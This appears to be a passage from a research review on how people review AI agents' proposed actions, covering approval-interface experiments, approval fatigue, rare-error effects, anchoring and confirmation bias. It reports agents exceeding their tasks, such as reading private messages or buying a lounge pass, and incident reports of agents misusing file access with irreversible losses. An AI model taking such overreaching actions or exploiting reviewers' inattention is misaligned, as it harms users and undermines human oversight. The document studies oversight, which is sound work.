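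Only the comparison between the log and the ledger isolates the effect of arrangement. After adjustment for the task, the length of the workflow, the order of trials and differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true difference with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may prevent many unsafe approvals or none. The ledger also seemed to save about five seconds per decision, though the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero.

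The ledger did not reduce mistaken approvals when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such proposals with either interface. They also saw only correct statements of the consequence. In a separate test, the monitor that would have to produce such statements missed 7 of 120 violations and was inconclusive on another 6.

### Better discrimination and a lower threshold

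Both sensitivity and criterion changed as the prompts showed more. With the conventional prompt, participants rejected 54 of 120 bad proposals, so H is 0.45, and 10 of 120 good ones, so F is 0.083. The corresponding z-scores are −0.126 and −1.383, which gives:

d' = −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26

c = −[−0.126 + (−1.383)] / 2 ≈ 0.75

With the ledger, participants rejected 91 of 120 bad proposals and 17 of 120 good ones. H is 0.758 and F is 0.142, with z-scores of 0.701 and −1.073:

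d' = 0.701 − (−1.073) ≈ 1.77

c = −[0.701 + (−1.073)] / 2 ≈ 0.19

Participants who had the ledger discriminated better and needed less suspicion before they rejected an action. All four groups were biased towards approval (c was positive in each), but the bias had mostly disappeared in the last group.

Running the formulas backwards gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. If Φ is the function that undoes z, turning a point on the bell curve back into the share to its left, then:

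H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

If the ledger had improved only discrimination and left the threshold unchanged (d' = 1.77, c = 0.75), the model predicts that reviewers would have approved about 45% of unsafe actions and 95% of legitimate ones. If it had moved only the threshold (d' = 1.26, c = 0.19), the predictions are about 33% and 79%. By this estimate, a greater readiness to reject accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%. Better discrimination accounts for the rest, and it also limited the rise in wrongly rejected work to about six percentage points.

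These figures come from pooled counts, and pooling usually understates d' when people's thresholds differ. They also depend on the assumption of two equally wide bell curves. Even so, an organisation that adopted such an interface should expect more refusals of good proposals along with fewer approvals of bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful the bad proposals are.

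### Prompts that keep coming

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study made 12 decisions, plus two for practice, while someone who works with a coding agent all day may face a hundred. A hundred decisions would take 55 minutes with the ledger, at its median of 33 seconds each, and 27 minutes with the conventional prompt. People don't spend that long, and there are at least two explanations for why their attention declines.

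Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A reviewer who has allowed sixty harmless requests might assume the next one is harmless too and approve it before reading it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

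Habituation and fatigue can have different causes, though writers on agents often use the terms interchangeably. A habituated reviewer can be fully alert and may well notice a prompt that looks different. A tired reviewer may miss that prompt too, and would benefit more from a break. So far, studies of agent approval have mostly recorded that scrutiny is low or falling, without distinguishing habituation from fatigue.

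In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

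Reviewers' attention lapses selectively, however. Three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they did not expect. This is a reasonable way to ration effort, but it depends on how a request looks, so a bad action that resembles the many before it gets the least scrutiny.

Some developers who are careful with certain types of action still seem to approve others without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

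Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code is no substitute for reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any sign in the code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was because heavy users hear about more incidents and also click through more prompts. The association remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, but a survey taken at one time cannot show what caused it. Still, awareness training looks like a weak solution on its own.

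Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

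The decline fits both habituation and fatigue. But even at the early rate, five in six testers approved the command before much repetition had taken place, so repetition cannot be the main reason the overall rate was so low. The test environment, where testers had little to lose, may have mattered more.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who saw it after 50 prompts may already have been faster clickers. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity or criterion. Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in people doing badly.

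Longer-term evidence comes from open-source software, where agents propose code changes, known as pull requests, and a person decides whether to accept them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code became about a fifth rarer between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

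One explanation is that the agents' code improved. All four main agents received updates during the seven months, and approving better code more often is not a bias. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

They argue against this explanation because approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and because reviewers who commented less approved more. The first point has some force, though people also learn what an agent is good at as they gain experience with it. The second is weaker than it looks, because reviewers who find fewer problems have less to comment on, so better code would produce the same correlation.

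Over the same months, approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They did approve more of the agents' changes, but this could be because the agents improved or because the reviewers became less careful.

### When almost every proposal is fine

When bad proposals are rare, even reviewers who aren't tired lean towards approval. If one proposal in 200 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

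Hossain and colleagues' reviewers would do worse than that on the same measure. If 10 of 2,000 proposals were bad and reviewers kept their rejection rates from the study, people with the ledger would reject 7 or 8 of the bad proposals and about 282 of the 1,990 good ones, for an accuracy of 85.8%. People with the conventional prompt would catch only 4 or 5 bad proposals but have an accuracy of 91.4%, because they would reject fewer good ones. In the study, where half the proposals were bad, the ledger had the highest accuracy of the four interfaces.

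With the ledger, about one refusal in 38 would be right, and the other 37 would hold up legitimate work. A reviewer who kept finding that refusals were unnecessary would also have good reason to refuse less.

Signal detection theory gives the threshold that such a person ought to settle on. At a point c, the bad-proposal curve is e^(d'c) times as high as the good-proposal curve. The reviewer should reject when that ratio exceeds the odds that a proposal is good, multiplied by the cost of a wrong refusal relative to a wrong approval. If p is the share of proposals that are bad, the best criterion is therefore:

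c* = (1/d') × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

If 1 in 200 proposals is bad, d' is 1.77 and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the optimal threshold c* is about 3. A reviewer using that threshold would reject fewer than 2% of the bad proposals. If missing a bad proposal does 199 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the greater harm offsets the rarity of bad proposals and c* is 0, so the reviewer should favor neither approval nor rejection.

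The ledger takes about 17 seconds longer per decision than the conventional prompt and catches 31 more of every hundred bad proposals. If one proposal in 200 is bad, stopping each additional bad one takes about three hours of extra reading and leads to some 38 extra refusals of good proposals. Three hours of reading is worthwhile if it keeps an agent from publishing a customer database, but not if it only prevents a misnamed file that takes a minute to fix.

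People lean towards "no" when the thing they are looking for is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Researchers have documented it in X-ray reading and airport baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students practised with feedback, then judged blocks of images without it, knowing what share of each block was cancerous. In blocks where 10% of the images were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, misses became rarer and false alarms more common.

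Epping and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate in the 10% blocks. If each person has a slightly worse than even chance of spotting a bad case, a majority has an even lower chance. For example, if three people each spot it 48.9% of the time, a majority of them would spot it only 48.3% of the time.

The images were unrelated to agents, and serious errors in an agent's daily work may be far rarer than one in ten. But the mechanism does not depend on blood cells. If reviewers of agents behave the same way, a second approver who sees the same stream of harmless requests will add less protection than a manager might expect, at least where the two decide by majority.

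Tests in which half the proposals are bad, like Hossain and colleagues', therefore probably overstate how well reviewers perform. The researchers name this as a limitation and suggest that future studies vary how often violations occur.

### Approving everything, or switching the prompts off

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier Anthropic post put the rate at 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve reflexively, and contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject.

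The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%, so someone who approves 97% could even be refusing too many. The contrast with plans is suggestive, but people reject plans for many reasons, such as thinking of something they like better. The experiment with the swapped command is much stronger evidence because the right answer was known.

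Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same span, people went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of its turns to about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it.

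Anthropic interprets these two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and someone who watches a run may well understand it better than someone who clicks through its approval prompts, but the data cannot show that watching works.

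Claude classified the reasons for the interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented real harm, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions finished without interruption. Interrupting also can't recall an email that has already been sent. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so some of the trend may reflect who remains rather than changes in individual behavior.

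The broadest collection of evidence on what happens when review fails is Zhong and colleagues' set of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Confirmed harm is described in 158 of the reports, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

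They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports belong to both groups. User review was seldom the only cause, as the model's behaviour contributed to 168 reports and the software around the model, including its permission rules, to 218.

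Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Their counts are consistent with that but can't establish it. People file reports when something breaks, not when a reviewer reads a prompt and presses "deny", so the collection can't show how often review works. The 80 cases of automatic approval also involve no misjudged prompt. Any misjudgement came earlier, when the user decided that checking was no longer worth the interruptions. Whether that was a bad decision depends on the odds and the stakes at the time, though 40% of the reports with a known outcome involved some loss that the user could not recover.

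Yan (2026) tested whether showing fewer prompts helps reviewers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the assigned tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

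One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The remaining participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions blocked in total |
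|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| AI model screens first | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not bring more scrutiny. With the AI screening, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreaching actions, yet participants approved nearly half of the prompts. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least, an adjusted 20 points less than the group that saw every prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them.

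Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32% for the first group and 61% for the rule-writers, so the gap remains.

The reason the rule-writers were so lenient is less clear. Yan recruited some of them later than the other groups, so assignment was not fully random. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category also saw no prompts in it, so the more permissive participants answered those prompts. That cannot explain why the group blocked less overall, because the total includes automatic refusals. The session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to cause the fatigue of a working day, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether fewer prompts would help someone who has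 already clicked through hundreds. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control over the agent, including those who had just approved most of the actions it should not have taken.

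## Anchoring and confirmation when the agent's proposal comes first

A reviewer usually reads what the agent wants to do before deciding what it should do. Someone preparing the invoice report themselves would first work out what the auditor may see and then make the file. The reviewer starts from "send report.csv", so the proposal can shape their judgement even when the prompt is complete and they are alert. Researchers have studied this effect mainly in people who estimated quantities, diagnosed patients or answered exam questions, so their results apply to agents' actions only by inference.

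### Two accounts of anchoring

An anchor can influence a judgment even when it is irrelevant. In a 1970s experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, retold in *Cognitive Biases Can Influence Doctors' Decisions*, participants spun a wheel of numbers and then guessed how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who spun a low number guessed much lower than people who spun a high one. Professionals are susceptible too. *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (De Brito Duarte and Campos, 2024) cites studies in which a house's listing price shifted later estimates of its value and an initial sentencing demand shifted the sentence.

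Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are given, adjust towards what seems right, and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks the answer lies between 20 and 40 would stop near 40 after starting from 50, and near 20 after starting from 5. If anchoring works this way, a reviewer's errors should lean towards the agent's proposal, and more time or effort should shrink them. This explanation suits decisions about refund amounts and other quantities, but it explains little about a choice between "allow" and "deny", where there is nothing to adjust.

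In the other main account, which the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed in the 1990s, an anchor changes what comes to mind. To judge whether 50 could be right, people look for reasons it might be, and then recall those reasons more easily than others. A proposal without a number can have the same effect. A reviewer who reads "send the summary report to the auditor" may more easily remember that the user approved the auditor than that the user restricted what the auditor could receive. The account also predicts that thinking longer can fail to correct the bias, because a reviewer who keeps thinking along the same lines finds more support for the proposal. Looking for reasons the proposal might be wrong should help more.

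The second account brings anchoring close to confirmation bias, and experiments often can't tell the two apart. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* proposes a design that could. Some doctors would get a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a meaningful one, such as a patient's own suggestion of a diagnosis. Half of each group would write down their hypotheses before the cue and half after it. If the neutral number shifted judgements, that would be anchoring alone. Recording which tests doctors order would also help, since ordering only tests that could support a diagnosis shows confirmation bias. An agent's proposal is much more like the patient's suggestion than the neutral number, so reviewers probably face both biases at once.

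### Measuring how far a judgement moves

Suppose a reviewer has to say how many invoices in a batch contain errors. Working alone, the reviewer would have estimated 20. The agent reports 50, and the reviewer settles on 35. The agent's number was 30 away from the reviewer's own and the reviewer moved 15, which is half the distance. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice. If I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate:

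weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I) = (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If a reviewer would have refunded $120 but allows $450 after the agent proposes $480, the weight is 330/360, or 0.92.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe several problems with this measure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. It is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. It falls below 0 when people move away from the advice and rises above 1 when they overshoot it, and researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which can distort the average. It can also change sharply with small revisions when the advice is close to the initial estimate. For example, a reviewer who goes from 48 to 53 after seeing 50 scores 2.5.

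Rosbach and colleagues therefore also use a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The example still gives 0.5, but this version discards the direction of the change. A reviewer who distrusts the agent and drops from 20 to 5 scores 15/(45 + 15), or 0.25, the same as one who moves a quarter of the way towards the agent's number.

Both formulas need an initial estimate, which a reviewer who sees the proposal first never makes. Researchers can instead ask the same person for an estimate on another occasion, or show different anchors to different groups. An index by Jacowitz and Kahneman uses the second method and divides the gap between the groups' median answers by the gap between the anchors. If one group sees 50 and has a median answer of 35, and another sees 10 and has a median answer of 17, the index is 18/40, or 0.45.

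### When moving towards the proposal is right

A weight of 0.5 shows influence, and influence can be rational. If the agent counted carefully, its 50 is evidence. Suppose the reviewer and the agent make independent errors that lean neither high nor low, with typical sizes s_r and s_a. The best weight to put on the agent's number is then:

w = s_r² / (s_r² + s_a²)

If the two are equally accurate, w is 0.5 and 35 is the right answer. If the agent's errors are half as large as the reviewer's, w is 0.8 and the reviewer should have moved to 44. People tend to move less. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards others' advice on average. A good anchor can improve judgement, for example when a doctor starts from how common a disease is.

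To show a bias, researchers need proposals they know to be wrong, reviewers who have evidence against those proposals, and a comparison group that judges the same evidence without seeing a proposal. Reviewers need the evidence because someone who can't tell right proposals from wrong ones should give both the same weight, and will sometimes follow a wrong one without being biased.

Researchers can calculate how much a proposal should have influenced a reviewer if they know how confident the reviewer would be without it and how often the adviser is right. Suppose the evidence alone would leave a reviewer 20% confident in answer A, and an adviser who is right 75% of the time chooses A over the only alternative. If the adviser's errors are independent of the reviewer's, the adviser's choice multiplies the odds on A by 75/25, or 3. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, so the reviewer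 should still think A is probably wrong. A reviewer who ends up at 70% has multiplied the odds by about nine, as if the adviser were right about 90% of the time. The excess could come from anchoring, confirmation bias or overestimating the adviser's accuracy.

If two groups get the same evidence and the same advice in a different order, a rational person should reach the same conclusion either way. An effect of order is therefore hard to explain as sensible trust, although it doesn't show which order produced the better judgement.

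Data from Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-cell experiment, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, show how hard it is to measure influence without such controls. The experts judged the same 20 images alone and with the AI, two weeks apart. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate had been closer to the truth than the expert's, and 0.30 when it had been further away. The experts apparently noticed some of the bad advice but were still influenced by it.

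These weights are probably too high, partly because no expert did the second round without the AI. An expert who looks at the same tissue twice gives somewhat different estimates, and the second can be closer to the AI's even if the expert ignores the AI, because both are based on the same tissue. Sorting the cases by whether the expert or the AI was closer to the truth adds to the problem. It puts the experts' unlucky first guesses in the group where the AI did better, and a second look would tend to correct those guesses anyway. The experiment suggests that bad advice had some influence but gives only a rough idea of how much.

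### A triage note that names a diagnosis

There is evidence from emergency medicine of how a first label affects doctors in ordinary work, without AI. In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a nurse records the reason for a patient's visit before a doctor sees the patient. If the patient is short of breath, the nurse may write only "shortness of breath" or may add "CHF", for congestive heart failure. Shortness of breath can also come from a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung that needs its own tests.

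Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 such visits between 2011 and 2018. Every patient already had a diagnosis of heart failure, but only 4.1% of the notes mentioned it. The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, recorded risk factors for a clot, and how severe and long-standing the heart failure was.

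| Adjusted outcome | Note names heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Patient tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Patient given a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

This is a natural experiment in the sense that similar patients got different notes without the researchers assigning them. The comparison is fair only if the note was unrelated to a patient's risk of a clot. The last row is the best evidence that it was, because patients with and without the label had clots about equally often. If so, the doctors had no good reason to test the labelled patients less, though they couldn't have known that at the time.

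However, nurses did not write the label at random. Labelled patients had more severe heart failure and fewer recorded risk factors for a clot. The researchers could adjust for recorded information, but not for signs such as coughing up blood, or for a nurse remembering that the patient often came in with heart failure. Ly and colleagues also acknowledge that the label may reflect what patients say. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" probably tells the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may be responding to the patient rather than the note.

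The diagnosis figures also rest on small numbers. The label appears on about 4,400 visits. Before adjustment, about two of those patients had a clot diagnosed in the emergency department, compared with about eleven expected from the rate among other patients. For clots within 30 days, the confidence interval runs from roughly a fifth fewer among labelled patients to a third more. The records would also undercount clots in labelled patients if doctors never looked for some of them. The evidence that testing fell is much stronger than the evidence that diagnosis was delayed.

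Ly and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring, but the pattern of tests fits confirmation bias at least as well. Doctors who read "CHF" ordered more tests that could support heart failure and fewer that could reveal a clot. For someone reviewing an agent, the closest equivalent to the triage note is the agent's description of its own step. A reviewer who reads "summary report" might similarly be less likely to open the attachment.

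### When the evidence arrives after the label

A reviewer who starts with too much faith in an agent might learn from its results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because both groups recovered at the same rate. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

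| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the "low sensitivity" label kept some patients from recovering. The average physician withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with that label, and six or seven more of those 13 would have recovered with it. In the second experiment, physicians judged an ineffective drug to be considerably effective and still thought it worked better for the patients the AI had favoured.

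The physicians' choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment they left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. Vinas and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias is partly responsible, since physicians gave the drug where they expected it to work. Reviewers who approve nearly everything have the same problem, because they seldom see what happens when they refuse.

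The gap between the two labels is weaker evidence of bias than it first seems. In the first experiment, the average physician could compare about 27 treated patients with one label and 17 with the other. In samples of that size, chance alone would produce a difference in recovery rates of 15 percentage points or more nearly three times in ten, so a physician who trusted the AI could reasonably have kept some of that trust. Vinas and colleagues concede that deference may have been sensible for an unfamiliar disease. They also did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and they had no group that worked without labels.

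Trust in the AI can't justify the ratings in the second experiment, where recovery was equally common with and without the drug. But the AI may not have caused those ratings. In both experiments the "high sensitivity" group got a rating close to 70, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians who judged by that percentage and overlooked the untreated patients would have overrated the drug with or without an AI.

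### Checking an answer already seen

Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple methods for this on questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one for 75% of the questions. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

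In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for their own answer, talked to a language model (GPT-3.5) for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. Half of them also read the model's best arguments for both answers before the conversation.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% that people would have scored by copying the model every time. The model was wrong on one of each participant's four questions. On those 192 questions, participants ended up with the right answer on 72 and the model's wrong answer on 120. The overall score implies that they were also wrong on about 100 of the other 576 questions, where the model was right. Departing from the model's answers therefore gained them 72 correct answers and lost them about 100.

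The changes in probability show how much weight participants gave the model. By the calculation above, they should multiply the odds on an answer by three when an adviser who is right 75% of the time recommends it. Participants multiplied the odds by about 3.8 on average, 4.5 when the model was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. On average, they gave the model only a little more weight than its reliability justified, and they could to some extent tell when to give it less. When they caught an error, it was often because they had asked enough questions to make the model contradict itself.

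Participants who had read arguments for both sides moved less, multiplying the odds by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (73% and 69%), and the probabilities people gave after reading both sides were slightly worse by a standard scoring rule.

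The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to find the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Domain experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead to the right answer.

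Searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if that claim didn't settle the question.

That reading is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The questions were hard enough that even an unbiased search might have favoured the wrong answer. To test this, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some people to do the same search without seeing GPT-4's answer. They did recruit ten people who worked without AI, but not as part of the randomised comparison. These ten averaged 73%. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the two worst scored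 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but the result raises the possibility that seeing an AI's answer hinders the most capable checkers and helps the weakest.

### Who should judge first

Having reviewers decide before they see a proposal might keep it from distorting their view. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which owns pet-care businesses. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of lung disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise them.

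The radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw the AI's assessment with the image, and on 89% when they made their own assessment first. Most findings were absent from most images, so agreement was bound to be high. Among findings that the AI had flagged as present, the radiologists agreed with 71% and 65%, respectively.

The researchers also isolated the effect of the flag. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and the screen showed a red triangle when the score reached 60%. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so any jump in the radiologists' decisions at that point comes from the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points when the AI's assessment came with the image and 11 points when the radiologist assessed the image first. Both groups ended up with the same information, so it is hard to attribute the difference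 to reasonable trust in the AI.

The extra influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings where experts usually agree, and where the correct answer is therefore most certain, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI shown with the image | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small for a study of 19 people, and the two groups were almost equally accurate overall (91% and 90%). The AI alone scored 94%. Both groups would have done better by following it more often, so the group that anchored on it more was not worse off.

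Deciding before seeing the AI's findings seems to have replaced one anchor with another. The radiologists who committed to provisional findings later revised only 70 of 10,560, and changed their minds on about 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. De Brito Duarte and Campos describe the general risk that when the AI's suggestion comes second, a person's own estimate becomes the anchor and a suggestion that differs from it has little effect. Deciding first protects reviewers from bad proposals, but it can also stop them from learning from good ones. The researchers in the radiology study expected the radiologists who decided first to take longer, but both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

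The closest later test is a randomised trial with human patients' cases, though it does not replicate the X-ray study. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors scored 85% on a scale covering possible diagnoses, evidence and next steps when the AI gave its opinion first. They scored 82% when they gave their own opinion first, up from 75% before they consulted the AI. The difference could be due to chance, as its confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of the doctor going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first.

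Counting only the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than the other group. But the trial included no deliberately wrong advice, and the AI alone scored higher than either group. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a proposal is bad, which is the case that matters most in review.

A person reviewing an agent's actions may have nothing to judge until the agent proposes something. A radiologist can read an X-ray without help, but someone asked to approve an email can't form a view of it before seeing it. They could still decide beforehand what an acceptable email would contain. For example, a reviewer who wrote down "totals only, no invoice rows" before opening the prompt would have a standard that did not come from the agent. No study described here has tested whether this works.

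A second AI has the same problem if it sees the first opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, it leaned towards those answers anyway. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false note about an expert's earlier verdict overturned up to 40% of AI judges' correct judgements, even though the judges had tools to check the work themselves.

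## Premature closure, or stopping the check too early

In premature closure, a reviewer accepts an answer and then stops reading or pays little attention to the rest. This differs from anchoring on an agent's proposal, which can happen even when the reviewer reads everything. Suppose the trace in the invoice case opens with "report checked, totals match the ledger" and records twenty steps later that the agent copied the raw rows. A reviewer who trusts the opening line and skims the rest will probably approve the email, despite the evidence against it in the trace.

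Most research on premature closure comes from medicine, where researchers plant a misleading detail in a written case and see how it affects the diagnosis. In a smaller set of studies, people search images. None of these studies involves an AI agent, so applying their results to people who review agents' actions is an inference.

### Two explanations and what they predict about time

The planted detail is called a salient distracting finding. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen has cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Much of the case points to cirrhosis, including years of heavy drinking, spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest and a liver with an irregular surface. But he also had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago, so a reader may conclude that the cancer has returned.

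One explanation for the wrong diagnosis is closure, in which the reader settles on cancer and pays less attention to the physical examination and the blood tests. The rival explanation is competition between hypotheses, also called cognitive conflict, in which the reader notices the signs of cirrhosis and spends time weighing them against cancer, but still chooses wrongly.

Both explanations predict more wrong diagnoses, so error rates can't show which is right. Reading time might, because closure should shorten it and competition should lengthen it. Until recently, researchers mostly inferred closure from evidence such as case records or doctors' incomplete lists of a patient's problems.

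### Timing 58 students

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* reports a randomised experiment that measured reading time. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues recruited 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates, who each diagnosed 12 different written cases. Four cases had no distracting finding, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. The format of each case varied between students.

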